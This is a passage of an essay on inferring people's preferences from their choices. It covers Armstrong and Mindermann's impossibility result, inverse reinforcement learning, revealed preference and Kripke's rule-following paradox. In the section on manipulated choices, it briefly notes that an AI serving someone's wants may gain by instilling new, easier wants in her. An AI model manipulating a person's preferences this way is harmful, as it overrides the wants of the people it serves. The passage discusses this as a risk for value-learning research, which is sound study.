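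*Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) measures how much of the predictable part of behaviour a model captures. It compares the model's errors with those of a crude rule and those of the best possible prediction from the same information. In one test, people had stated the sure sum that was worth as much to them as a simple lottery. The crude rule predicted that they would name the lottery's average payout, and the best prediction was the average answer people actually gave for each lottery.

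A version of prospect theory closed about 95% of the gap between the two. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, values gains and losses relative to a starting point and weights probabilities much as Buchak's risk function does. A model with only a few adjustable numbers can therefore do nearly as well as a full table of average answers, which is impressive compression. But the 95% covers only what we can predict from the lottery alone, so it leaves out differences between people. The model's success also doesn't settle whether its weights are a bias, since Buchak and a defender of expected utility could both use it to make the same predictions.

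With more data, the simple models lose some of their advantage. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to find the utility function that best predicted the choices under expected utility theory, then did the same with weighted probabilities, and then removed further restrictions. The most accurate models let the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair. A model that switched between two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities was nearly as accurate. A single fixed utility function therefore doesn't predict these choices best, though much of the variation may come from how much effort people put into difficult comparisons.

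Centaur predicts human choices without an explicit utility function. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) made it by training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur outperformed psychologists' own models at predicting the choices of people whose data was not used in training. It could also predict choices after some changes to the tasks.

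Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes tests that replaced the task's instructions with an order to pick a particular option. A person would have followed the order, but Centaur often went on giving the answers that would have been right in the original task. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, when most people manage about seven.

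Even without such faults, Centaur wouldn't be a short description. The language model behind it has 70 billion parameters, so a message that included them would be thousands of times longer than the record of choices. The message could be much shorter if the sender and receiver both already had the language model, but then most of what they knew about people would be in that model, which nobody had counted in the message's length or divided into goals and quirks.

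Accurate prediction is enough for some purposes. A firm that wants to know how many employees will stay in its pension plan can use the woman's 516-bit description, because the forecast is the same whether or not "sticks with defaults" is a mistake. An adviser who wants to help her needs to know whether it is a mistake, because the advice to change the default or leave it alone may depend on the answer.

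Dennett gives an example of the same difference in *Real Patterns*, which contains a sentence about copy editors with many wrong vowels. A copy editor would normally correct them, but Dennett wanted them printed because they were the point of the sentence. A program that compressed the page without loss would have to reproduce every wrong vowel, and it would do so in the same way if they had been typing mistakes.

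## Does the shortest description find the right preferences?

Before we can fit a utility function to anyone's choices, we have to assume something about how that person gets from what they want to what they do. The woman's adviser may therefore be unable to settle whether keeping a default is a mistake by finding the shortest description of her choices, even though it lists her goals and her quirks separately.

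*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, a post on LessWrong, begins by assuming that people maximise a utility function perfectly. We look for the simplest function that would make an ideal decision-maker behave as people do. Because an ideal decision-maker makes no mistakes, the function has to explain people's mistakes as preferences. If a donor offers the same sum for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, the function must give the extra birds no value. If an employee never gets round to filling in a form, it must give her a preference for leaving the form blank. The best-fitting function therefore includes people's hindsight bias, poor use of evidence and limited intelligence along with what they want, and an AI that maximised it would try to preserve them all.

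We could instead build every bias that psychologists have documented into our model of the decision-maker. The fitted function would then leave those biases out, but it would still absorb any that psychologists had missed. We couldn't detect the error from the record of choices, because a function that contains the missing bias fits that record perfectly well. We could also mistake a preference for a bias. If we list the Allais choices as an error and Buchak is right about them, the function will omit a real attitude to risk.

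The compression view seems to avoid both problems because it doesn't fix the decision-maker in advance. We look for the goals and the way of pursuing them together, and keep the combination with the shortest description.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out what this search finds. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p. R serves as a utility function and gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner is the procedure, biases included, that turns R into actions. Together they produce a policy, p(R), which specifies what the person would do in every situation she could face. If p(R) is her actual policy, the pair is compatible with her, and we can call it a decomposition of her behaviour.

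Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. They then prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given the right planner, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy in question. For example, a woman who saves every month may want to be rich and plan well, or she may want to be poor and plan badly.

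Some ambiguities in a utility function are harmless, such as the choice of zero and unit. Others disappear if we watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between preferences and biases remains even when we know everything a person would ever do, because we don't know how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be.

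To show what is at stake, they borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Suppose a helper acts on the woman's behalf. The helper's regret is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one for her:

regret = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of the helper's policy under R)

Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. In a single choice between two options, for example, the largest possible regret is 2, when the helper picks an option worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A helper that always picks the same option risks that full regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its average regret in the same case is 1, and no other method has a better worst case. So a helper that knows everything about her behaviour but nothing about her planner can't guarantee a lower regret than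 it would get by tossing a coin.

This is a worst case, and we rarely think a person's real wants are the ones that would make our guess most disastrous. But to call those wants unlikely, we need a way to rank the compatible pairs, and the obvious one is to rank them by simplicity.

### Five accounts of the same 1,000 choices

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They construct "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. One has a perfect planner and a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does. Another has a planner that produces the person's policy whatever the reward, and a reward of zero for everything. We can also take any compatible pair and flip both signs, so that the reward R becomes −R and the planner pursues the opposite of the reward it is given.

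All of these can describe the woman whose 1,000 choices took 516 bits to record. Suppose her habit of keeping defaults works like a bonus added to the score of the option already in place. The description then needs 200 bits for her scores and 30 for the bonus, wherever we put it.

| Account | Planner | Utility function | Bits for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Picks the higher score, after adding a bonus for the default | Her scores for twenty features | 230 |
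| Liking | Picks the higher score | The same scores, plus points for being the default | 230 |
| Reversed | Picks the lower score, after subtracting a bonus for the default | Her scores with every sign flipped | 230 |
| Imitation | Picks the higher score | 1 for whatever the bias account predicts, 0 for the alternative | Slightly over 230 |
| No wants | Does whatever the bias account predicts | 0 for everything | Slightly over 230 |

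Correcting each account's errors takes the same 286 bits, because all five make the same predictions, but they imply quite different advice. On the bias account, the adviser should move her out of a poor default. On the liking account, moving her takes away something she values, so the new plan has to be better by more than the bonus. An adviser who followed the reversed account would choose the pension she would hate most. If the imitation account is right, she already does exactly what she wants in everything. If she has no wants, it doesn't matter what the adviser does.

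The same ambiguity affects manipulated choices. Suppose a misleading advertisement persuades her to buy something. We can say that she now wants the product and is buying it rationally, or that her wants are unchanged and the advertisement made her act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions fit, and that an AI that serves her wants may gain by giving her new ones that are easier to satisfy.

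The proof that degenerate pairs are short applies to any person. It starts with the shortest compatible pair. One brief instruction runs that pair to obtain the policy, and another turns the policy into a degenerate pair. The degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most the length of those two instructions. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can state such instructions briefly. Without this condition, somebody could design a language in which a single 0 stood for the decomposition they favoured and every rival took millions of symbols.

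Favouring fast programs, as Freeman's speed prior did, makes little difference. A fixed planner with no reward runs as fast as the policy. The imitation account looks slower, since its planner has to compare every action with what the woman would do, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner that recognises the pattern in the reward function's code and skips the comparisons. Some people suggested to them that the planner and the reward function should be about equally long. We could meet this requirement by using the imitation account in half of situations and the no-wants account in the rest.

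### Could the intended account still be the shortest?

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair that produces her behaviour. But the intended pair, the one we would recognise as a fair account of the person, might itself be the shortest. The no-wants account would then be longer, because it would contain the intended pair plus an instruction. Even a small difference in length matters, because ten extra bits make an account about a thousand times less probable.

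A defender of the compression view can therefore use simplicity to argue against the imitation and no-wants accounts of the woman, but not against the reversed and liking accounts, which are at least as short as the bias account. If she had ten separate habits like the one about defaults, we could class each as a bias or a liking, which would give 1,024 accounts of about the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, and they offer arguments but no proof. One argument concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A degenerate pair only has to produce the price, while the intended pair also has to state how much of each price comes from the anchor and how much from taste,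 and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

That argument is weaker than it looks, since any account of what people pay, degenerate or not, must include the difference between chocolate and wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument from disagreement is better. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais case, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If two observers know all the same behaviour but divide it differently into preferences and biases, at least one of them is relying on something other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to the long history of failed attempts to derive people's values from what they do, which they describe as indicative rather than as proof.

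In a published review of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS questioned this step. The submitted draft assumed that a fair decomposition is complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, and objected that the result relied on a constant that might be very large. The authors' explanation convinced the reviewer, who raised the score but still thought the worst-case regret result added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved.

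Another reviewer objected that no human performed any task in the paper, and that existing methods come close enough to good performance without recovering the true reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) offers impressive evidence for the second point. It describes a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Such methods assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. This is a normative assumption, meaning a premise about what counts as an error, and it has to be added because behaviour alone does not supply it. It seems safe enough for drivers on familiar roads, but it also implies that the default suits employees who never open the pension form.

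### Invisible angels and unwanted coffee

The argument might seem to prove too much, because it also applies to physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another LessWrong post, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favor one theory over the other. We prefer general relativity because it is simpler, but an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites.

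Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behavior but lead an AI to act differently. A commenter gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. An AI might infer that he doesn't really want it and drinks it because of some limitation, and so help him stop. It might also reason that a man who has never tried heroin would seek it out after trying it, and conclude that he wants heroin and abstains by mistake. Both conclusions can fit everything he does, given a suitable theory of his errors.

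Another commenter pointed out that the angels would matter to somebody who cared about their welfare. This seems to identify the right difference between physicists, who can usually ignore the parts of a theory that don't affect its predictions, and the adviser, who wants to know about one of those parts.

### Is a preference a fact about a person?

In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong argues that people make normative assumptions all the time without noticing. For example, programmers who want to remove clickbait from a website might collect examples, train a program to recognise more, and correct its mistakes. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't really want to see, so the programmers judge somebody's preferences each time they label an example, even though the process resembles teaching a program to recognise dogs. Users mostly agree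 with their judgements, because humans make similar assumptions about one another.

The commenter Veedrac accepted the mathematics but denied that it applied to physical people. Veedrac imagined a chess program that looks for the move with the highest score. We can flip the sign of every score, have the program look for the lowest, and run it on a machine that stores positive numbers the way ordinary machines store negative ones. The same wires then carry the same signals. If one arrangement of wires counts both as competently trying to win and as incompetently trying to lose, the difference is in how we describe the program.

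Veedrac thought that a difference between people and their descriptions could break the tie. A map of a mountain is just as simple upside down, but a physical system that descends the real mountain may be much simpler than one that climbs its inverse. Similarly, misery may be bad in itself, not just something people happen to avoid. A person who competently pursues good experiences could then be simpler than one who incompetently pursues bad ones, even if the two descriptions are equally short.

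Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that saying someone has a preference is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett's interpretations were meant to predict what people do, while Armstrong wants to find out what would satisfy them. The most convenient interpretation for one purpose may be useless for the other. We interpret each other in much the same way because we share the same machinery for empathy, so our interpretations feel like facts. An AI could predict humans perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

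Veedrac answered with an analogy to temperature. We can number temperatures so that hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scale is simpler, but some things are still hotter than others.

This seems right as far as it goes, because having a choice of scales doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. If suffering is bad for the person who suffers, we can reject the reversed account of the woman. But this assumes that people generally want what feels good to them, and that we can tell which physical states feel good. Veedrac regards these as facts about conscious minds that a sufficiently clever observer could learn, but Armstrong doubts that an observer without human empathy would learn them. Even if Veedrac is right, we can't choose between the bias account and the liking account, because the woman probably feels very little when she leaves her printer settings alone.

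### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case where two people want opposite things but behave identically. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards.

Two different procedures in her head could lead to the same action. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above 50%. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, in which case she estimates her chances from his behaviour and calls if they are below 50%.

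An observer who could read these procedures would know which Alice he was facing, as long as he knew what their parts meant. If a line of the program is labelled "chance of winning", he has to trust the label. Brains have no labels, so he has to assume that certain states in her head represent winning, or cards, or Bob. We could also watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would work in practice, but only because we would rely on our usual assumptions about people.

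Philosophers have disagreed about where such an interpretation should start. In the 1970s David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine his beliefs and desires, whereas Donald Davidson in effect began with facts about behaviour. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), programmes like Davidson's have gradually fallen out of favour, and those like Lewis's can take account of the mechanisms inside the head. Alice's case supports Lewis on this point. But a brain scan might still fail to separate biases from preferences, since both may use the same machinery. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example of moral ideas about purity, which reuse part of the emotion of disgust.

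### More people and more books

Applying the simplicity test to many people at once doesn't by itself separate preferences from biases. If 10,000 people keep their defaults, writing a liking for defaults into each person's utility function would take 300,000 bits, while putting the habit into a planner they all share would take only 30. But we could also write the liking once, in a shared part of the utility function, and the two descriptions would again be equally short. To break the tie, we would have to assume that whatever people have in common belongs to the planner. That assumption would also class the dislike of pain as a bias, which few of us would accept, because almost everyone dislikes pain.

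Armstrong argues that the impossibility result still holds even if the evidence includes everything people have written as well as everything they do. Psychologists write in textbooks that anchoring is a bias, but an AI could treat a textbook as more behaviour to explain, like a dishonest politician's speech, without accepting its claims as true.

In Armstrong's hopeful scenario, a few labelled examples would be enough. We might tell the AI that a particular case of anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. If it generalised from these examples as we would, it could start to treat the psychology textbook as evidence about people's minds and learn the rest from it. We would still be making a normative assumption, both in choosing the labels and in hoping that the AI extends them as we would. In the pessimistic scenario, the AI extends them badly because biases are too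 varied to form a natural group. Armstrong thinks anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. The AI would then keep making mistakes wherever the programmers hadn't yet supplied a label, however often they corrected it.

### Tasks with known goals

A more practical suggestion is to learn the planner separately. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* proposes paying a representative sample of people to do tasks with simple goals while researchers record everything they do. Since the researchers chose the goals, they can attribute any departure from them to the planner. They can then use that planner to infer what people want in other situations.

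We could try this on the woman with a game in which one option is already selected and we pay her $10 whenever she picks the option with more points. If she keeps leaving worse options in place and giving up the money, her habit seems to be a bias. This is the best evidence so far for choosing between the bias and liking accounts, but it rests on two normative assumptions. The first is that she is only after the $10, when she may also want to finish quickly or may value leaving things alone at more than $10. The second is that she uses the same planner for her pension as for our game.

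Rohin Shah and colleagues developed a related method in 2019. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, a planner with many adjustable parameters starts out nearly rational, with random slips, and then adapts to fit someone who errs systematically. They call the method a promising first try. Besides training on examples of planning, it can rely on the assumption that people are not too far from rational. That assumption would exclude the reversed account of the woman, since someone who reliably gets the opposite of what she wants is about as far from rational as possible.

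The LessWrong post also raises the problem of incomplete models. If a person's planner depends on the whole state of her brain, the post's author would not trust any model learned from less information than a brain contains. The post estimates this at tens of petabytes. That standard is probably too strict, since an adviser can correct for a person's tendency to keep defaults without modeling her whole brain. But a planner learned from a small set of tasks will miss any bias that those tasks didn't bring out, and the fitted utility function will include that bias as if it were a preference.

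### What we can recover once we assume a planner

In recent work, researchers in economics and machine learning mostly assume a particular planner instead, and ask how much of the utility function the choices then determine. Rawat and Rust survey two such fields, one in each discipline, and note that both assume people maximise an expected reward over time. Even under that assumption, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

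*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states exactly how much of a utility function remains undetermined when the planner is known and the data are unlimited. Suppose we credit a woman with five extra units of utility for every day she spends at home, and charge her each day the discounted value of the credit she can expect the next day. Over time the charges cancel every credit after the first day's, whatever she does, so her choices don't change. This works for any credits that depend only on her situation, and no amount of data will show whether they are part of what she wants. The ambiguity is harmless as long as her circumstances stay the same. If her office moves next door, the old charges no longer match the credits she can now expect, and the original and altered utility functions may lead to different choices.

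*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes further assumptions about the utility function to try to separate a special weight on the present from ordinary discounting. Typically, the assumption is that some change in a person's circumstances affects her future but not her enjoyment today. If she behaves differently after the change, the difference must then come from how she weighs the future. We would still have to decide whether giving the present special weight is a mistake.

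*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) addresses the dispute about biases more directly. In its model, every choice reflects two systems working at the same time, one of which has a deliberate ranking of the options. If the model is right, choices from sets of two and three options are enough to determine that ranking uniquely. An option can rank high even if people rarely choose it. This gives the adviser what she wanted, a preference recovered from biased choices, but only if she accepts that people choose as the model describes and that the deliberate ranking represents what they really prefer.

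Models of rational inattention treat some apparent biases as rational. They assume that attention is costly and that people spend it as well as they can, so an employee who never reads the pension form may be sensibly saving effort. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that in a basic version of such a model, an observer can infer the cost of attention and part of the utility function from a person's choices, even if the person's beliefs are wrong and the observer doesn't know them. Recovering the rest of the utility function is much harder unless the observer knows what the person believed beforehand, as with the museum and the picnic.

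We can also recover less from the same data when we allow more kinds of planner. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) examines whether the frequency of each choice in a population determines the mix of attitudes to risk among its members. It does if everyone follows a model of disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to disappointing results, but not in a broader class of models, which require only that a mixture of two gambles is never better or worse than both of them.

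### The bubble puzzle

Lewis found that beliefs and desires can be ambiguous even if we assume a person is perfectly rational. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops an argument Lewis sketched in 1984. Suppose we know everything Karl would choose given any evidence. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, hits the near end, and catches the notes as they fly up. The natural explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes hitting the seesaw will make him rich.

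In Williams's alternative, Karl is sure he lives in a bubble world, where everything within a few hundred miles of him is as it seems but everything beyond that is nothing like our world. He wants to be rich in a bubble world and doesn't care what happens to him in a normal one, so he hits the seesaw.

The trick works for all of Karl's choices. We can group possible worlds that match in everything he could perceive or do. In the theory of choice Williams uses, an action's value depends only on each group's probability and average value, so we can change the figures inside a group as long as we preserve those two. Suppose a group contains a normal world with a probability of 0.09 and a value of 10, and a bubble world with a probability of 0.01 and a value of 0. The group's probability is 0.1 and its average value is 9. If we swap the two worlds' figures, both stay the same, and so do Karl's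 choices. Lewis's own theory of rational choice blocks the original version of the argument, though Williams offers ways to generalise it.

The bubble reading would mislead anyone who acted on it. A woman who gives money to protect birds on distant ponds may never see the ponds, only the charity's letters. On the bubble reading, she believes the ponds don't exist and wants the letters to keep arriving anyway. A helper who accepted this would conclude that she doesn't care whether any real birds survive.

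As a remedy, Lewis proposed that some things are more eligible than others to be objects of thought because they are built from more natural properties, and that the correct interpretation of a person favours them. This resembles a preference for simpler interpretations, with an added assumption about what people are likely to think about. It works well against the bubble interpretation, since a world that stops making sense a few hundred miles away is an odd thing to believe in. It helps less with the pension, because wanting things to stay as they are is about as natural as wanting a larger income.

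## Is it circular to judge preferences by a function fitted to them?

Suppose we did agree on a planner, fitted a utility function to a woman's preferences, and then used that function to decide which of her preferences were valid. Peterdjones complained in 2011 that a test like this is circular. The complaint can mean several things, and answering one does little to answer the others. It could mean that a utility function has no content, because people always choose whatever has utility for them. It could mean that a function fitted to her preferences is bound to approve of them all. Or it could mean that we can't fit the function properly until we know which of her choices were mistakes.

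### A record that no utility function fits

The economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1962 that utility was "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Utility is whatever makes people want to buy things, and our only evidence that things have it is that people buy them. If that were all utility meant, no choice could count against the claim that somebody maximises utility.

But some choices do count against it. Suppose a woman buys apples and bread in two different weeks and spends $9 each time.

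| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 loaf | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 loaves | $6 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had $3 left for more food. If more food is always better for her, the week 1 basket must have the higher utility. In week 2 she could have bought the week 1 basket and had $3 left, so by the same reasoning the week 2 basket must have the higher utility. Therefore, no utility function that always increases with more food can fit both choices.

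In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle to fitting a utility function to a record of what someone bought and the prices she faced. A cycle is a chain of baskets in which she bought each one when she could have afforded the next, and bought the last when the first was strictly cheaper. Some utility function that rises with the amount of every good fits all her purchases if and only if the record contains no cycle. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the many results that grew out of Afriat's theorem.

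The proof shows how to build the function. Suppose the woman had bought one apple and four loaves in week 1, and four apples and one loaf in week 2. She would have spent $6 each time, and the other basket would have cost $9, so there is no cycle. We can score any basket by its cost at whichever week's prices make it cheaper. Both of her baskets score 6, and nothing else she could have bought for $6 in either week scores more.

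Real people's choices contain cycles. The woman in the table scores 0.67 on the scale used for the Dutch households, because her budgets would have to shrink by a third to remove the contradiction.

Robinson was still partly right. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that if we assume nothing else about the utility function, every record of purchases fits one that gives all baskets the same number, because a person who is indifferent between all baskets could buy any of them. To have a test that someone can fail, we must also assume that she prefers more to less, which her purchases don't tell us. That assumption is harmless for groceries, but it is not clear what "more" would mean for an employee deciding whether to fill in a pension form.

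Purchases that pass the test can also fit more than one function. The woman's consistent purchases fit the function in the recipe, but they fit the sum of the square roots of the two quantities equally well. The recipe's function ranks nine apples and no bread equal to three of each, while the sum of square roots ranks the nine apples lower. We would need to see more of her purchases to choose between them.

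The reply to Robinson works only if we describe the options without looking at what the person chose. Otherwise we can treat apples in week 1 and week 2 as different goods, much as Broome's traveller could distinguish two ways of staying at home, and the contradiction in the table disappears. Donald Davidson came close to recommending this. He argued that it makes no sense to measure length with numbers unless "longer than" is transitive, and that we must interpret "preferred to" in the same way (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If we always did so, we would explain away every cycle, and Robinson's charge of circularity would apply again.

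The comparison with length suggests a limit, though. If a metal rod measured longer at noon than at dawn, we might say it had expanded in the heat, and we could check this with a thermometer. Similarly, the woman may have had visitors in week 1 who loved apples. That would be a good reason to treat the two weeks differently, because we could find out about the visitors without looking at her shopping.

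### When the function and the person disagree

A utility function can have content and still be useless for criticising the preferences it was fitted to. Peterdjones suspected that Freeman's utility function would confirm whatever a person already preferred.

A utility function fitted to a person's choices needn't agree with all of them. The function in the compression example disagreed with 100 of the woman's 1,000 choices. We could even fit a function to 999 of her choices and test it on the one we left out, so that this choice had no influence on the function. But a disagreement doesn't tell us whether the choice or the function is wrong. The function may simply have failed to predict her choice, just as a forecast of a dry day is wrong if it rains.

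Freeman says the function is neither valid nor invalid, which treats it like the forecast. This avoids the circularity, because a function that is only a description isn't being used to judge anyone's preferences. But Freeman's AI was supposed to serve people's preferences and not their weakness of will, and for that the function has to be more than a forecast.

This leaves Freeman with a dilemma. A complete description would include the biases, as Peterdjones objected, and an incomplete one needs a reason for what it leaves out. Elsewhere in the exchange, Freeman gave something like a reason by defining preference as everything that drives a person's behaviour, provided the person isn't suffering from false beliefs, poor planning or purposeless behaviour such as a seizure.

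Poor planning is harder to exclude than false beliefs. A plan is poor if it serves the person's goals badly, but we were supposed to learn her goals from the utility function. Peterdjones compared a strong preference that someone shouldn't have to a fervent belief that is false. Freeman replied by asking what experiment could show that a preference was wrong. That is a good question, but it also applies to Freeman's definition. What experiment would show that an employee plans badly, if she could equally well just like defaults?

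Brevity can't be the reason either, because some absurd accounts of a person are nearly as short as the sensible ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general doubt in an essay on why people who don't believe in objective moral truths should bother with moral theory. He compares moral theorists to statisticians fitting a curve to data. Statisticians like simple curves because simple models tend to be a better guide to the truth. But if there is no separate truth about what a person should value, it isn't obvious why she should care that her values lack a compact description. She might want one to predict her own choices, but Carlsmith answers that "ethics is not about self-prediction", and that people can make entirely predictable errors.

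### Plus, quus and slips

If we discard the choices we consider mistakes before fitting the function, a good fit doesn't show that we discarded the right ones. Suppose a man drinks tea on 60 mornings and coffee on 40. A preference for tea fits perfectly if we discard the coffee mornings as mistakes, and a preference for coffee fits perfectly if we discard the tea mornings. Keeping the drink he chose more often would assume that people are usually right, but an employee who always sticks with bad defaults is usually wrong.

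Saul Kripke found a similar problem in arithmetic. He presents it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains it in detail. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Her past answers all fit addition, but they also fit an invented rule called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. When asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant quus, so she should have said 5.

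The sceptic is surely wrong, but Kripke asks which fact about her makes him wrong. Her past answers can't be that fact, because they fit both rules.

One answer is that what she means by "plus" depends on the answers she is disposed to give, and she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Of Kripke's several objections to this dispositional view, the most relevant here is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she would answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If her answers determine what she means, she must be following some other rule perfectly, rather than making mistakes in addition, as we would like to say. We can call her answers mistakes only if we already know that she meant to add.

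Choices raise the same problem. If what a person would choose determines what she wants, her choices can't be mistaken. If we dismiss some of them as mistakes, we rely on an idea of what she wants that we didn't get from her choices.

Appealing to what she would do under ideal conditions doesn't establish whether she intends to add. For very large sums, we would have to imagine her with a bigger brain and a much longer life, and Kripke points out that nobody knows what she would answer then, since she might go mad. We could instead ask what she would answer if she could carry out her intentions with numbers of any size, but to know that she would give the sum, we would already have to know that she intends to add.

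Freeman's rule that whatever reflection changes was never a preference also relies on ideal conditions, because it identifies a person's preferences with those that would survive reflection. Peterdjones called this definition arbitrary, and Kripke's argument helps explain why. People are disposed to reflect well on some occasions and badly on others. Freeman recognised this, and distinguished changing one's mind for good reasons from giving in to suggestion and sloppy thinking. If every kind of reflection counts, then a woman whom a salesman talks out of saving for her old age never wanted to save. If only good reflection counts, we have to say which reflection is good, and defining it as the kind that leaves her with her real preferences would be circular.

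One participant in the exchange observed that thinking about our preferences can change them, and that this happens more often with high-level moral preferences than with simple tastes. If so, Freeman's rule would also have the odd consequence that a liking for strawberry ice cream is a safer example of a preference than a commitment to equality.

In a passage reproduced in *Some more proposed solutions to the skeptical paradox* (Speaks, 2008), David Lewis argued against Kripke's sceptic that adding is more natural than "quadding", because quadding requires doing something different when the numbers get big and adding doesn't. Somebody could mean quadding, but she would have to say or think something that pointed to it, and otherwise addition "can win by default".

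Lewis's appeal to naturalness differs from the appeal to simplicity that Kripke had already rejected, though the two may look alike. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a university course handout, explains Kripke's reason with the example of electrons. We can't see electrons, so we judge theories about them partly by their simplicity, but a being who could observe them directly wouldn't need to. Simplicity helps us find a fact, and the sceptic denies that there is a fact to find. For Lewis, the naturalness of addition is part of what makes it true that she means addition. If he is right, we can also say that the woman who has trouble with sixes is making mistakes. As with the pension, naturalness helps less when the rival interpretations are about equally natural.

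Jackman argues in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that all of a person's uses and dispositions contribute to what a word means, so no disposition has to fix the meaning on its own. Any one of them can be wrong if it conflicts with others that are more firmly entrenched. For example, a man may be disposed to call a distant, poorly lit raccoon a "cat". This is a mistake because he would call it a raccoon if he were closer and the light were better, and he firmly believes that shining a torch on a cat doesn't turn it into a raccoon. We can identify the mistake without first sorting his dispositions into good and bad ones. If the sceptic could show that the woman's most entrenched dispositions favoured quus, Jackman would accept that she had meant quus all along.

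We can treat preferences the same way. If a shopper is more committed to moving her $50 to the larger number of birds than to her first offer, the first offer was a mistake.

### Adjusting judgements and principles together

Jackman's way of identifying mistakes is close to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and applied it to justice. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and with general principles. Where they conflict, she gives up whichever she is less sure of, until her judgements and principles are consistent.

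This is plainly circular. She trusts her principles and her judgements because each fits the other. But she may have to give up any principle or judgement along the way, so the method can overturn the judgements she started with.

Carlsmith discusses a well-known example. Each of these claims seems right by itself, but they can't all be true:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
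- It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

Suppose a woman has just bought a suit and is sure that she did nothing wrong. She looks for a difference between the distant child and the child in the pond. One is far away, but she thinks she would have to save a drowning child on another continent if she could do it by pressing a button. Other people could save the distant child, but she doesn't think a crowd of idle bystanders would excuse her at the pond. If she is more confident of these judgements than of her right to buy the suit, she will conclude that buying it was wrong. She reaches this conclusion by her own standards, without learning any new facts.

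The method also makes sense of an argument that Peterdjones offered as an example of reasoning that changes a preference and not just a belief: "If you approve of womens rights, you should approve of Gay rights". Freeman couldn't think of a plausible system of reasoning in which this argument was valid. But suppose a man supports women's rights because he thinks a person's sex shouldn't determine what the law allows. A law that lets Anna marry Bill but forbids Carl to marry him violates that principle, so the man has to give up either the principle or his support for the law. The argument won't persuade someone who supports women's rights for a different reason.

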